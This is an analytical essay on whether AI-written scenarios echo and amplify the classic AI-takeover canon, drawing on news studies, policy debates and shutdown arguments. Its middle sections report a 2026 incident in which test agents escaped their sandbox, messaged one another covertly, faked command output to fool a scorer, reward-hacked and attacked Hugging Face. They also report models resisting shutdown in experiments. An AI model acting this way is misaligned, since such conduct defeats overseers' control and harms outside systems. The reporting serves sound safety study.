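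The form of the writing may matter as much as its source. Tice and colleagues also tried adding only fiction, including versions of public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well than their main documents, and they point out that most of a long story is plot and scenery. By that reasoning, a short essay stating exactly what a superintelligence would do could have more effect per word than a novel. But the main documents also matched the test questions more closely, which may fully explain the difference. Baines and colleagues found that models learned a rule less well from documents that only described it than from documents that included examples of a model following it, which would favour stories over essays.

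An early version of Claude 4 repeated material that can be traced to AI-safety research rather than to film. Anthropic had published an experiment on deceptive AI that involved an invented chicken company, Jones Foods. According to Anthropic's safety report, which a reader quoted under TurnTrout's post, the model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods as if the company had really been involved in its training. Transformer adds that the model sometimes took on the role of the deceptive AI from that research, and that Anthropic needed extra measures to stop it.

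## Do model-written scenarios amplify one line of thought and crowd out others?

An early version of Claude 4 mentioned Jones Foods, an invented company from AI-safety research. The rest of the canon could also turn up in new text, because models now write a good deal of what people read and some of what later models train on. Amplification means the canon's storylines become more common in new text than they were in the text people wrote. Crowding out means they take space or attention from other accounts of AI risk.

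One line of thought can be amplified without crowding out others. Suppose a magazine prints ten stories about AI takeovers and ten about surveillance one year, then thirty about takeovers and ten about surveillance the next. The share of stories about surveillance falls from half to a quarter, but their number stays the same. Whether surveillance gets less attention from readers depends on how many of the stories they read.

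### The accounts that could lose out

Much writing on existential risk assumes that a catastrophe would be a single decisive event, in which a superintelligent system wipes out humanity or ruins its future. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh describes another route, in which smaller harms accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. People usually discuss these harms as ethical or social problems, and none of them would end a civilisation by itself. For example, fake videos might weaken trust in a country's elections, and automated trading might destabilise its banks. A cyberattack that the country could once have survived might then bring it down.

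*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) also describes a slow process, but one in which people lose influence over the systems that run their society. Ordinary incentives are enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to listen to them. If automated companies supply most of its revenue instead, that reason weakens, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

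*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts and points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The canon's standard plot assumes this too, so a writer who replaces a sudden takeover with a gradual one changes the speed and mechanism but keeps the steady rise in what AI can do.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, separates that rise from its effects on society. The paper distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is an innovation. Diffusion happens as people adopt the product and adapt their work to it. Narayanan and Kapoor see a big gap between models and products, and they warn that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. In a scenario based on this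 view, a laboratory breakthrough would begin a long process of adoption instead of deciding who rules the world. Fast progress in models does not refute the view, because it is about how quickly organisations put new abilities to use.

Other accounts place the danger in the people who control AI. One concerns the concentration of power in a few companies or states. Here the AI's makers keep their power, unlike in the canon's plot, where the AI takes it from them. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought this risk had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, even with practical safeguards in place. Only four of the other 23 risks stayed above that level: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

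Misuse is when someone deliberately uses an AI that works as intended to do harm, for instance to build malware or a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of advanced AI into five areas and lists misuse and crime first. Catastrophic and existential risks come last, after false information, failures of critical systems, and social harms.

Critical scholars start from harms that already exist, such as discrimination and surveillance. Oldenburg and Papyshev's example of this group is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which holds that technology should serve the needs of communities, especially marginalised ones, and that refusing to build a harmful system can be the right choice. A scenario that opens with the system already running excludes the choice not to build it.

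The table applies each account to the same invented beginning, in which a government hands its welfare payments to an AI system.

| Account | Main cause of the harm | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The AI system | It hides its real aim until officials can no longer switch it off |
| Accumulating harms | Many separate failures | Wrong decisions, fraud and rumours wear down trust until a bank run topples the state |
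| Gradual disempowerment | Ordinary incentives | Each office cuts staff to save money, and in the end no official can change the rules |
| Normal technology | Slow and clumsy adoption | Staff work around the system for ten years while claimants wait |
| Concentration of power | The ruling party | It uses the system to reward supporters and starve opponents |
| Misuse | Criminals | They use AI to invent thousands of claimants and empty the fund |
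| Present harms | The agency that bought the system | It wrongly accuses poor families of fraud |

The accounts overlap, and a good scenario could combine several, but they differ on whom to watch. For example, the first row suggests a need for a reliable off switch, which would do nothing about the ruling party in the fifth.

### What the news puts first

The last row of the table resembles the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands, which investigative journalists helped to expose. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) cite that scandal as a reason to consult the news when listing the harms AI can cause. They collected English-language articles that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported an effect of AI and summarised each negative effect. This produced 47,731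 summaries of harms from 16,312 articles in 27 countries.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election manipulation, fake news | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, lost creativity, poorer mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual harassment | 8.3% |
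| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control, misalignment | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Societal harms appeared in seven times as many articles as existential harms. Economic harms, which are part of the societal category, appeared in about a quarter of all articles. An article can count towards several categories.

Comparing the 7.2% with the 88% of model answers that named loss of control would be unfair, because Kauk asked the models about extinction or permanent disempowerment, whereas journalists mostly cover what has happened or seems about to happen. News coverage is a poor guide to the most likely cause of extinction, but it gives an idea of how much a set of scenarios about "AI risk" in general would leave out if every one ended in a takeover.

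GPT-4o's sorting was also far from perfect. On a sample that people had already sorted, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and about 15% of its labels were irrelevant to the harm. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories, of twelve, that it recognised best. One of the categories they dropped covered social structure and power. So although GPT-4o was only sorting other people's stories, its errors meant that the results can't show how often the news discusses the concentration of power, which is one of the rival accounts.

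The risks that news articles emphasized varied by region and political leaning. Existential risks featured in 9.0% of articles from Europe and the Middle East and were least common in African coverage, where 55.6% of articles featured societal harms. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). News in other languages might differ, and the researchers couldn't read roughly three-quarters of the articles they found because of paywalls and dead links.

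### From canon text to new scenarios

In two projects, researchers used models to help turn canon material into large numbers of new scenarios. They did this deliberately, so the projects don't show what models write by default, but they do show that a short text can lead to many scenarios.

Tice and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts on AI safety and had it write test questions. They print one of the passages it used, three sentences from *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The resulting question leaves out the fictional company, the race with China and the divided oversight committee, and keeps only an AI with its own values making the decision alone.

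Six other models then wrote the invented documents. For each question, the AI makes the misaligned choice in about 2,800 documents and the aligned choice in roughly as many. If the successor question was typical, three sentences from *AI 2027* led to some 5,600 documents. The whole collection has nearly 15 million documents, and OpenAI later trained its own models on some of them.

Half of the documents show an AI behaving well, so the project multiplied stories in which an AI chooses between good and bad conduct more than it multiplied stories of doom. The choices vary, from whether to deceive people to whether to seek power, but the AI always makes them. None of the 5,600 documents about the successor would be about who owns the company, unless a model happened to add that.

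The other project, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), asked a language model to list works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. Working from memory rather than the original texts, the model then described the key moments and invented other choices that the machine could have made. This produced 9,056 questions from 824 films, series, novels and scientific books. In the question based on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI built to make paperclips could convert all atoms, including those in people, into more paperclips.

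People judged which choices were acceptable in a small sample of the questions. The machines in the original works had chosen acceptably in 21.2% of cases, while a model without special instructions agreed with the human judgements in 79.4%. A model can therefore help spread the idea of the paperclip maximizer while rejecting the maximizer's choices. The story still determines which question the model answers.

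The model also changed some of the stories when it worked from memory. In *The Terminator*, the computer Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself. In the model's version, Skynet reasons that a nuclear strike will preserve life on the planet. This replaces self-defence with a worthy goal taken to an extreme, which is closer to Bostrom's work than to the film. But this is one error across thousands of questions, and other films have used the same motive, so it doesn't show that the canon caused the change.

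Sermanet and colleagues also had the model turn the stories into rules meant to make real robots safer. From Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a play about a robot revolt, it derived a rule that forbids violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. The rule carries over the play's assumption that a robot may fight back. The researchers noticed that some of the rules leaned towards conflict, and attributed this to science fiction's reliance on it.

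### A feedback loop with a limit

Amplification could increase with each generation of models if they learn from text that earlier models wrote. None of these studies measured how much model-written text about AI risk ends up in training data, so the following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that 60% of human-written AI scenarios follow one storyline and 40% follow a single rival. Models write 30% of all new scenarios, people write the other 70%, and each new model trains on the latest mixture. The models sharpen what they learn by squaring the shares, as in the earlier example of preference training. If p is the leading storyline's share of the training text, its share of the next batch of text is

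0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

| Round | Share of the training text | Share of what models write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 63% | 74% |
| 3 | 64% | 76% |
| 4 | 65% | 77% |
| Settled | 65% | 78% |

The leading storyline's share of model-written text rises from 69% to 78%, but its share of all text rises by only about five points, because the share of human-written scenarios that follow it stays at 60% in every round. Even if models wrote nothing else, its overall share would reach only 72%, with 42 points from people and 30 from models. If developers added each new batch to the old text instead of replacing it, the overall share would settle at the same level, but more slowly.

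The level at which the leading storyline's share settles depends on how much of the text people write. If models wrote 60% of it, the share would settle near 81%. If each model learned only from its predecessor's output, the storyline's share of that output would rise from 69% to 84% and then 96%. The last case is most relevant to post-training, where some developers train one model on another's answers.

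The example also assumes that people are unaffected by what models write. An author who reads a hundred takeover scenarios may well write another, which would raise the 60% and remove the fixed limit. But editors get tired of familiar plots, so an author might avoid the storyline. Developers can also remove model-written text or give more weight to rare material.

The same loop shrinks the share of a storyline that starts out less common than its rival. A storyline with 20% of human text and a single rival would settle at about 15%. The loop would therefore increase the canon's share only where the canon is already the most common storyline, as it may be when a request mentions superintelligence and danger. For ordinary requests about the future, another storyline is probably more common.

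The optimism of AI companies is one line of thought that model-written scenarios might amplify. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from late 2024 by chief executives of AI companies: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett finds that both present advanced AI as the next stage of history, admit some risks within a hopeful story, and make the companies that build it seem indispensable. Futures in which AI develops more slowly, or under other institutions, "simply do not appear".

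The futures for 2050 that Lantta collected feature well-regulated, helpful AI and have more in common with these essays than with *AI 2027*. The similarity doesn't show that the essays influenced them, because hopeful writing about technology is common. A feedback loop that ran on requests like Lantta's would spread hopeful stories and leave less room for other lines of thought, including the canon. Barkett's evidence is a close reading of two texts, so it can't show how readers or models responded to them.

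### Space in a set of scenarios

Crowding out is easiest to see when the number of scenarios is fixed. If a planning team has room for only ten, each one about an AI takeover leaves one fewer for other topics.

Suppose the team asks for ten scenarios of AI catastrophe, and each independently has an 88% chance of being about loss of control, the share that Kauk found for first choices of cause. All ten would be about loss of control in

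0.88¹⁰ ≈ 28%

of such sets. Another 38% of the sets would contain exactly one scenario about something else, so about two-thirds of teams would see at most one alternative. A cause with a 10% chance per scenario, like the AI race, would be missing from 35% of the sets. A cause with a 1% chance, like organisational failure, would be missing from 90%.

These figures are only an illustration. Kauk's models picked a cause from a list, and they might write about a different one if they weren't given a list. The 88% also applies only to outcomes as extreme as extinction.

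The assumption of independence is wrong as well. Kauk's figure averages over 241 models, whereas a team would probably use one or two, and many models nearly always repeat their first answer. In the extreme case, where each model always names a single cause, 88% of the teams would get ten scenarios about loss of control, and 10% would get ten about an AI race. A team with a single model could thus have a much higher than 28% chance of getting only scenarios about loss of control. Asking for ten different scenarios in one conversation would reduce that chance, because the model's earlier scenarios would be part of its input.

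Assigning each scenario a single cause also hides some of their variety. Kauk's description of an AI race includes competition that leads people to "cede control to AIs" and companies that come to depend on AIs. A story of gradual disempowerment could therefore count as an AI race or as loss of control, depending on which sentence the reader thought most important.

One line of thought can also crowd out others within a single scenario. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them. For example, "The system stopped her payments" leaves out the minister who signed the contract. Rehak also denies that current systems have agency in any meaningful sense, but the point about responsibility doesn't depend on that, because even a highly capable AI agent runs on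 someone's computers under someone's instructions.

The academic literature on existential risk has a similar gap. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that almost none discussed the material, economic or political conditions that the futures they described depend on, such as chips, investment and ownership. Most treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. The search terms included "rogue AI" and "existential risk", which partly explains the focus on dangerous machines. But they didn't exclude papers that discussed material, economic or political conditions, so the lack of such discussion is more informative. A model trained on these papers would have few examples of takeover stories in which a chip shortage or a bankrupt supplier changes the outcome.

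The canon may also crowd out other scenarios because its stories are easy to tell. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, which make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but added that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. Gradual disempowerment lacks the villain and turning point of a takeover, so a story about it could easily be dull. Human writers face the same difficulty, so models did not create the advantage that takeover stories have, though they may add to it.

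### Public attention and policy

In a set of ten scenarios, each one about extinction takes a place from another topic, but public concern has no fixed total, so people who start to worry about extinction can go on worrying about their jobs. The strongest evidence on this comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025).

Three online experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of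 the *New York Times*, so the participants who read about AI risk were responding to model-written text.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the third and largest experiment, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

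One result does suggest crowding out. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment found no such drop, so the result may have been due to chance.

The experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines once. Years of reading about AI takeovers might have a different effect. Rating scales also let participants score every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded, with suitable caution, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

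According to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, campaigners' messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They argue, partly from tests of messages on 1,063 people, that concern rises when a message is about something closer to people's daily lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, a large number of takeover scenarios might change what people read but have little effect on what they worry about.

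Critics of existential-risk narratives often worry more about governments than about the public. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the mainly hypothetical issues that leading international governance initiatives discuss. *Big bang, low bar*, in a discussion of such critics, quotes a demand from editors at *Nature* to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

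Bareis and colleagues give two examples of the Center for AI Safety's influence on policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the center's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. The center also helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models, set up an oversight board and made large companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention given to one possible future is taken from other futures or from present problems.

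These examples show that the narrative reached powerful people, but they are weaker evidence that it crowded out anything else. California's governor vetoed the bill, and if it had become law, its rules on testing and liability might also have reduced some nearer-term harms. Bareis and colleagues offer the examples as background, and their review of 81 papers did not measure what governments did.

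Rival narratives have influenced policy too. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, critical scholarship on present harms informed the European Union's AI Act. They link the catastrophic-risk work of Britain's AI Security Institute to existential-risk thinking, but add that the institute also studies more immediate problems such as misuse and bias. They say a 2025 American executive order reflects the accelerationist view that AI is a race and that regulation could hold the country back.

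The debate over existential risk and present harms can overlook people in the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It then argues that neither side adequately describes what AI could do to the global South, and gives the example of misinformation in Kenya. A set of scenarios that balanced AI takeovers against biased hiring software in London would still leave out such harms.

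*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the critics with Hoes and Gilardi and concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and suggest interviewing the people involved. All the examples of policy influence in this work involve speeches, open letters and bills that people wrote. Scenarios written by a language model could affect policy in the same way if officials used them for planning, but these studies did not look for cases of this.

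## Are the echoes a fault, or are the models repeating good arguments?

If the canon is right about AI, scenarios that lean heavily on it may be accurate. A well-read person asked to explain how machines could end human power would probably turn to Bostrom and Omohundro too. They and their readers spent decades on the question while most AI researchers worked on other things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% of AI experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

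The canon's defenders also point to events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped write against its first year. They found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July, and they judged most of their non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. But these predictions are about how fast AI improves, and a scenario can get that right and still be wrong about what the AI does next.

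### The events of 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the canon's own writers, published a book in September 2025 arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, says that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. It says that AI agents began "breaking loose" inside OpenAI in May and hacked other companies in July, and that agents manipulated people in a similar incident involving Anthropic. It also borrows a description of the OpenAI agents as a series of secret "civilizations" that gathered resources, chose leaders, made sacrifices for the group and investigated their own mortality.

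OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), confirms the outline. The agents were taking a hacking test in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

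Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour during the main week, 7–13 July. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within four hours the agents had a method for producing the hidden code for any task. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

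The two summaries support most of the description that Yudkowsky and colleagues borrowed, though neither mentions agents investigating their own mortality. The table compares the incident with four ideas from the canon.

| Idea from the canon | What the agents did | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group | Good |
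| Self-preservation | Some ended their own runs early to get the others information about the scorer | Poor for single agents, better for the group |
| Treacherous turn | They faked the output of commands to mislead the scorer, but rarely seemed to want to deceive people | Partial |
| One agent with one fixed goal | Hundreds of agents took up one another's aims and got in one another's way, and some refused to take part | Poor |

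The same facts could equally be described as an organisational failure, a cause that only 1% of the answers in Kauk's test named. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how important those findings were. The company's monitoring of the agents' written reasoning did not cover this test. OpenAI estimates that, if it had, it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding the models in ChatGPT can reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

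Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, sees the incident as a step towards takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" there. She imagines agents that keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's research. But she says the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or play a long game. Her 50% is an impression of how large the next jump would have to be, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover.

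Others see no rogue AI. In *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, Salvaggio (2026) calls 2026 "the year of rogue AI that wasn't" and praises a papal encyclical for recognising AI as a tool of power consolidation. In *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, the blogger ndurner argues that the OpenAI models were reward hacking, or scoring well by unintended methods, and had not chosen their own goal.

That last point is true, but it doesn't count against the canon. The paperclip maximizer didn't choose its goal either, only the means, and OpenAI says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. The incident lacks the second half of the canon's plot, in which the AI keeps the power it has gained and uses it against people.

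### Do the old arguments fit language models?

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) makes the case that the arguments of Bostrom and Omohundro, who wrote before language models existed, have aged badly. In its strong form, the orthogonality thesis treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. But developers train a language model to imitate human writing, so its goals should be roughly human. Better reasoning skills haven't turned these models into maximisers either. In one version of Bostrom's story, an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips, can never be certain that it has counted correctly, and so converts the solar system into counting equipment. The article describes this behaviour as hard to picture in Claude or GPT-5.

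The article also questions the intelligence explosion. Peter Salib, one of its writers, had argued that a rational AI might refuse to build a more capable successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals. *AI 2027* avoids this obstacle by having Agent-4 work out how to make its successor loyal.

The article raises an objection to its own main argument. Reasoning models go through a second phase of training that rewards correct answers, however the model reaches them. The same kind of training produced AlphaZero, which plays board games in ways people sometimes find incomprehensible. Such training could pull a model away from the human habits it learned by imitation.

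The July incident suggests that this worry was justified. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one training run and that training had reinforced it. Most of the agents already had the right code, some for days, but kept attacking another company's systems because they weren't sure the scorer would accept their code. This is uncomfortably close to Bostrom's machine recounting its paperclips, although the agents' doubt came from a published paper describing a stricter version of the test, while Bostrom's machine would keep doubting whatever it read.

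Another objection is that people supply much of what is frightening in the best-known stories about AI. Quanta Magazine's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) examines one that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human on the website TaskRabbit and claimed to have poor eyesight. The transcripts show that researchers told the model to hire someone on TaskRabbit, gave it an account, a credit card and a false name, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. The model did come up with the lie about eyesight itself. Quanta Magazine later corrected its own description of how the humans had helped.

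The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has told a story about a chatbot that learned its operators planned to replace it and copied itself to another server. The Quanta essay similarly traces this story to a test in which researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". Omohundro's argument for self-preservation depends on that premise, which the researchers supplied in their instructions.

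Hinton told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed, saying that a person who goes to fetch you coffee does not first try to acquire all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further, arguing that only a system that, like a living cell, must act to keep existing could care about surviving, and that such a system would put survival before any task.

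Quanta's writer concluded that there is no reason to fear AIs that trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell them to. Three months later, the OpenAI agents attacked a real company without being told to. People had told them to hack something, though, so they departed less from their orders than the AIs in the canon's stories do. Di Paolo's argument concerns what a system cares about, but a chess program defends its king without caring about it, and a program could resist shutdown the same way. Mitchell herself warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role. Her doubt about self-preservation holds up better, because some of the July agents gave up their own runs to help the others.

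The most careful criticism, Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), concerns the objection that people could switch off an AI that misbehaves. The canon's answer is that an AI with almost any goal will resist, because survival helps with almost any goal. Thorstad finds two gaps in this argument. First, an AI may have several goals, and one may be to respect people's wishes, so resisting would help with some goals and hurt others. Second, the argument for existential risk needs the AI to resist shutdown when staying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin most goals that involve people, so the argument must also assume that the AI gives human welfare little or no weight.

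Experiments only partly fill these gaps. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad, who reviews the original experiment, says it gave no model the chance to do serious harm.

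Thorstad also questions the assumptions behind the mathematical arguments. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training fixes an AI's preferences only in the situations it has met, and that every set of preferences consistent with its training is equally likely. In a suitably chosen new situation, each set that favours shutting down can be matched with a different one that favours carrying on. The chance of shutdown is then at most one half, and it falls towards zero as the number of other options grows. Thorstad replies that real models generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one just because albino snakes are new to it.

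Thornley (2024) proves a theorem that, under its assumptions, an AI that expects to do better by staying on will prevent anyone from pressing its off switch. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the moment when a person asks the AI to stop. The request is a sign that something may be badly wrong, and an AI that cared at all about the outcome would take it into account.

An argument's missing premises may still be true, and the July incident makes some of them look less far-fetched. Models can generalise bad habits as well as good ones. OpenAI believes, for example, that the secret messaging grew out of training in which it had allowed agents to work together. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. An AI can evidently recognise what people want and still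 act against it under fairly weak pressure. But OpenAI describes no case in which a person asked an agent to stop and it refused, so Thorstad's question about a clear, urgent request remains open.

### Is a model's agreement evidence?

Even if the canon is entirely right, someone who has already read Bostrom would learn nothing new about AI from a model that repeats it. An answer is evidence for an idea only if the model is more likely to give that answer when the idea is true than when it is false.

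An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that loss of control is the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. Models trained on the canon would name it 88% of the time if that were right, and 80% of the time if it were wrong, because they would have read the same texts either way. One such answer should raise the person's estimate to

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.80) ≈ 52%

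If the models would give the answer 88% of the time in both cases, the estimate should stay at 50%.

The danger is that the person might treat many such answers as independent. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.88 / 0.80 = 1.1, so if a hundred models all named loss of control, the odds would rise from even to nearly 14,000 to one. Almost all of that confidence would come from counting the same texts repeatedly.

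Statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective number of independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of opinions and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from averaging estimates. The average of n independent estimates, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If the errors are correlated, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same as for n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates.

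Kauk tested 241 models. If r is 0.8, they are worth

241 / (1 + 240 × 0.8) = 241 / 193 ≈ 1.2

independent opinions. Testing more models would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, or 1.25. If r were 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about 2 opinions, and if it were 0.2, about 5. (The effective number of causes, 1.3, measured something else, namely how varied the models' answers were.)

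The value of 0.8 for r is an assumption. Kauk's results can't supply the real value, because r concerns errors, and accurate forecasters would also agree with one another. The close agreement on a probability of around 10% could therefore come from shared texts or from shared good judgement. To measure r, researchers would need to check how often the models are wrong in the same way on many questions with known answers. There is reason to expect a high value, because the models share training data and are trained on one another's output.

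Human opinions need the same correction, because many AI researchers have read the same books and heard the same talks. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.2, the 1,321 who answered the question about extinction or disempowerment would count as about 5 independent opinions. Hinton has given an estimate of 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. A model that bases its estimate on an expert survey repeats such guesses, and averaging its figure with the survey result counts the experts twice.

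A model's view should count for more when it draws on evidence that the canon's writers didn't have. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the July agents at work. If a model read all of them and counted how often an agent tried to avoid being stopped, the count would be new information, and people could check a sample of it. The method would have to be able to give an unwelcome answer, because a model that found a treacherous turn in every transcript, whatever the agents had done, would add nothing. By contrast, Kauk's models had no web access, so any whose training text ended before July 2026 could not have considered the incident.

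A new argument is different because its strength doesn't depend on who produced it. If a model gave a good reason for one of the premises that Thorstad found missing, readers could judge each step for themselves, however many other models agreed. A model's estimates would also deserve more weight if it had forecast well on questions that have since been settled, though mainly on similar questions, and extinction is not much like any of the settled ones.

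## How can scenario writers detect the echo and widen the range?

A scenario team can run a small experiment to find out how much of the canon its chosen model puts into scenarios. The team can do this without knowing whether the canon is right.

### A test with matched prompts

The test compares requests that differ in one respect. These three would do:

- "Describe how advanced AI could change the world by 2040."
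- "Describe how AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task could change the world by 2040."
- "Describe how superintelligence could change the world by 2040."

The last two prompts mean roughly the same thing, but only the last contains a cue word, so comparing them shows the effect of that word. Without the middle prompt, the team couldn't tell whether "superintelligence" had led the model to draw on the canon or just to write about a more powerful machine. Mentioning danger probably affects the output too, so the team could repeat the test with "cause a catastrophe" in place of "change the world".

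The team sends each prompt about 96 times, always in a new conversation. Someone who won't rate the scenarios removes the prompts, replaces the cue word wherever it appears, and shuffles the scenarios. Two raters then read every scenario and record borrowed names, storylines and assumptions separately. Their written guide should exclude anything the prompt asked for, such as a very capable AI.

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had two raters judge whether a scenario depicted a given harm fully, partly or not at all. The scenario passed if at least one rater said "fully" and neither said "not at all".

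The team should also check how far the raters agree beyond chance. If two raters each find an echo in 90% of the texts, they would agree on about 82% of them even by marking texts at random (0.9² + 0.1²). An agreement rate of 91% would then be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The figure of 96 comes from the standard formula for estimating a share:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

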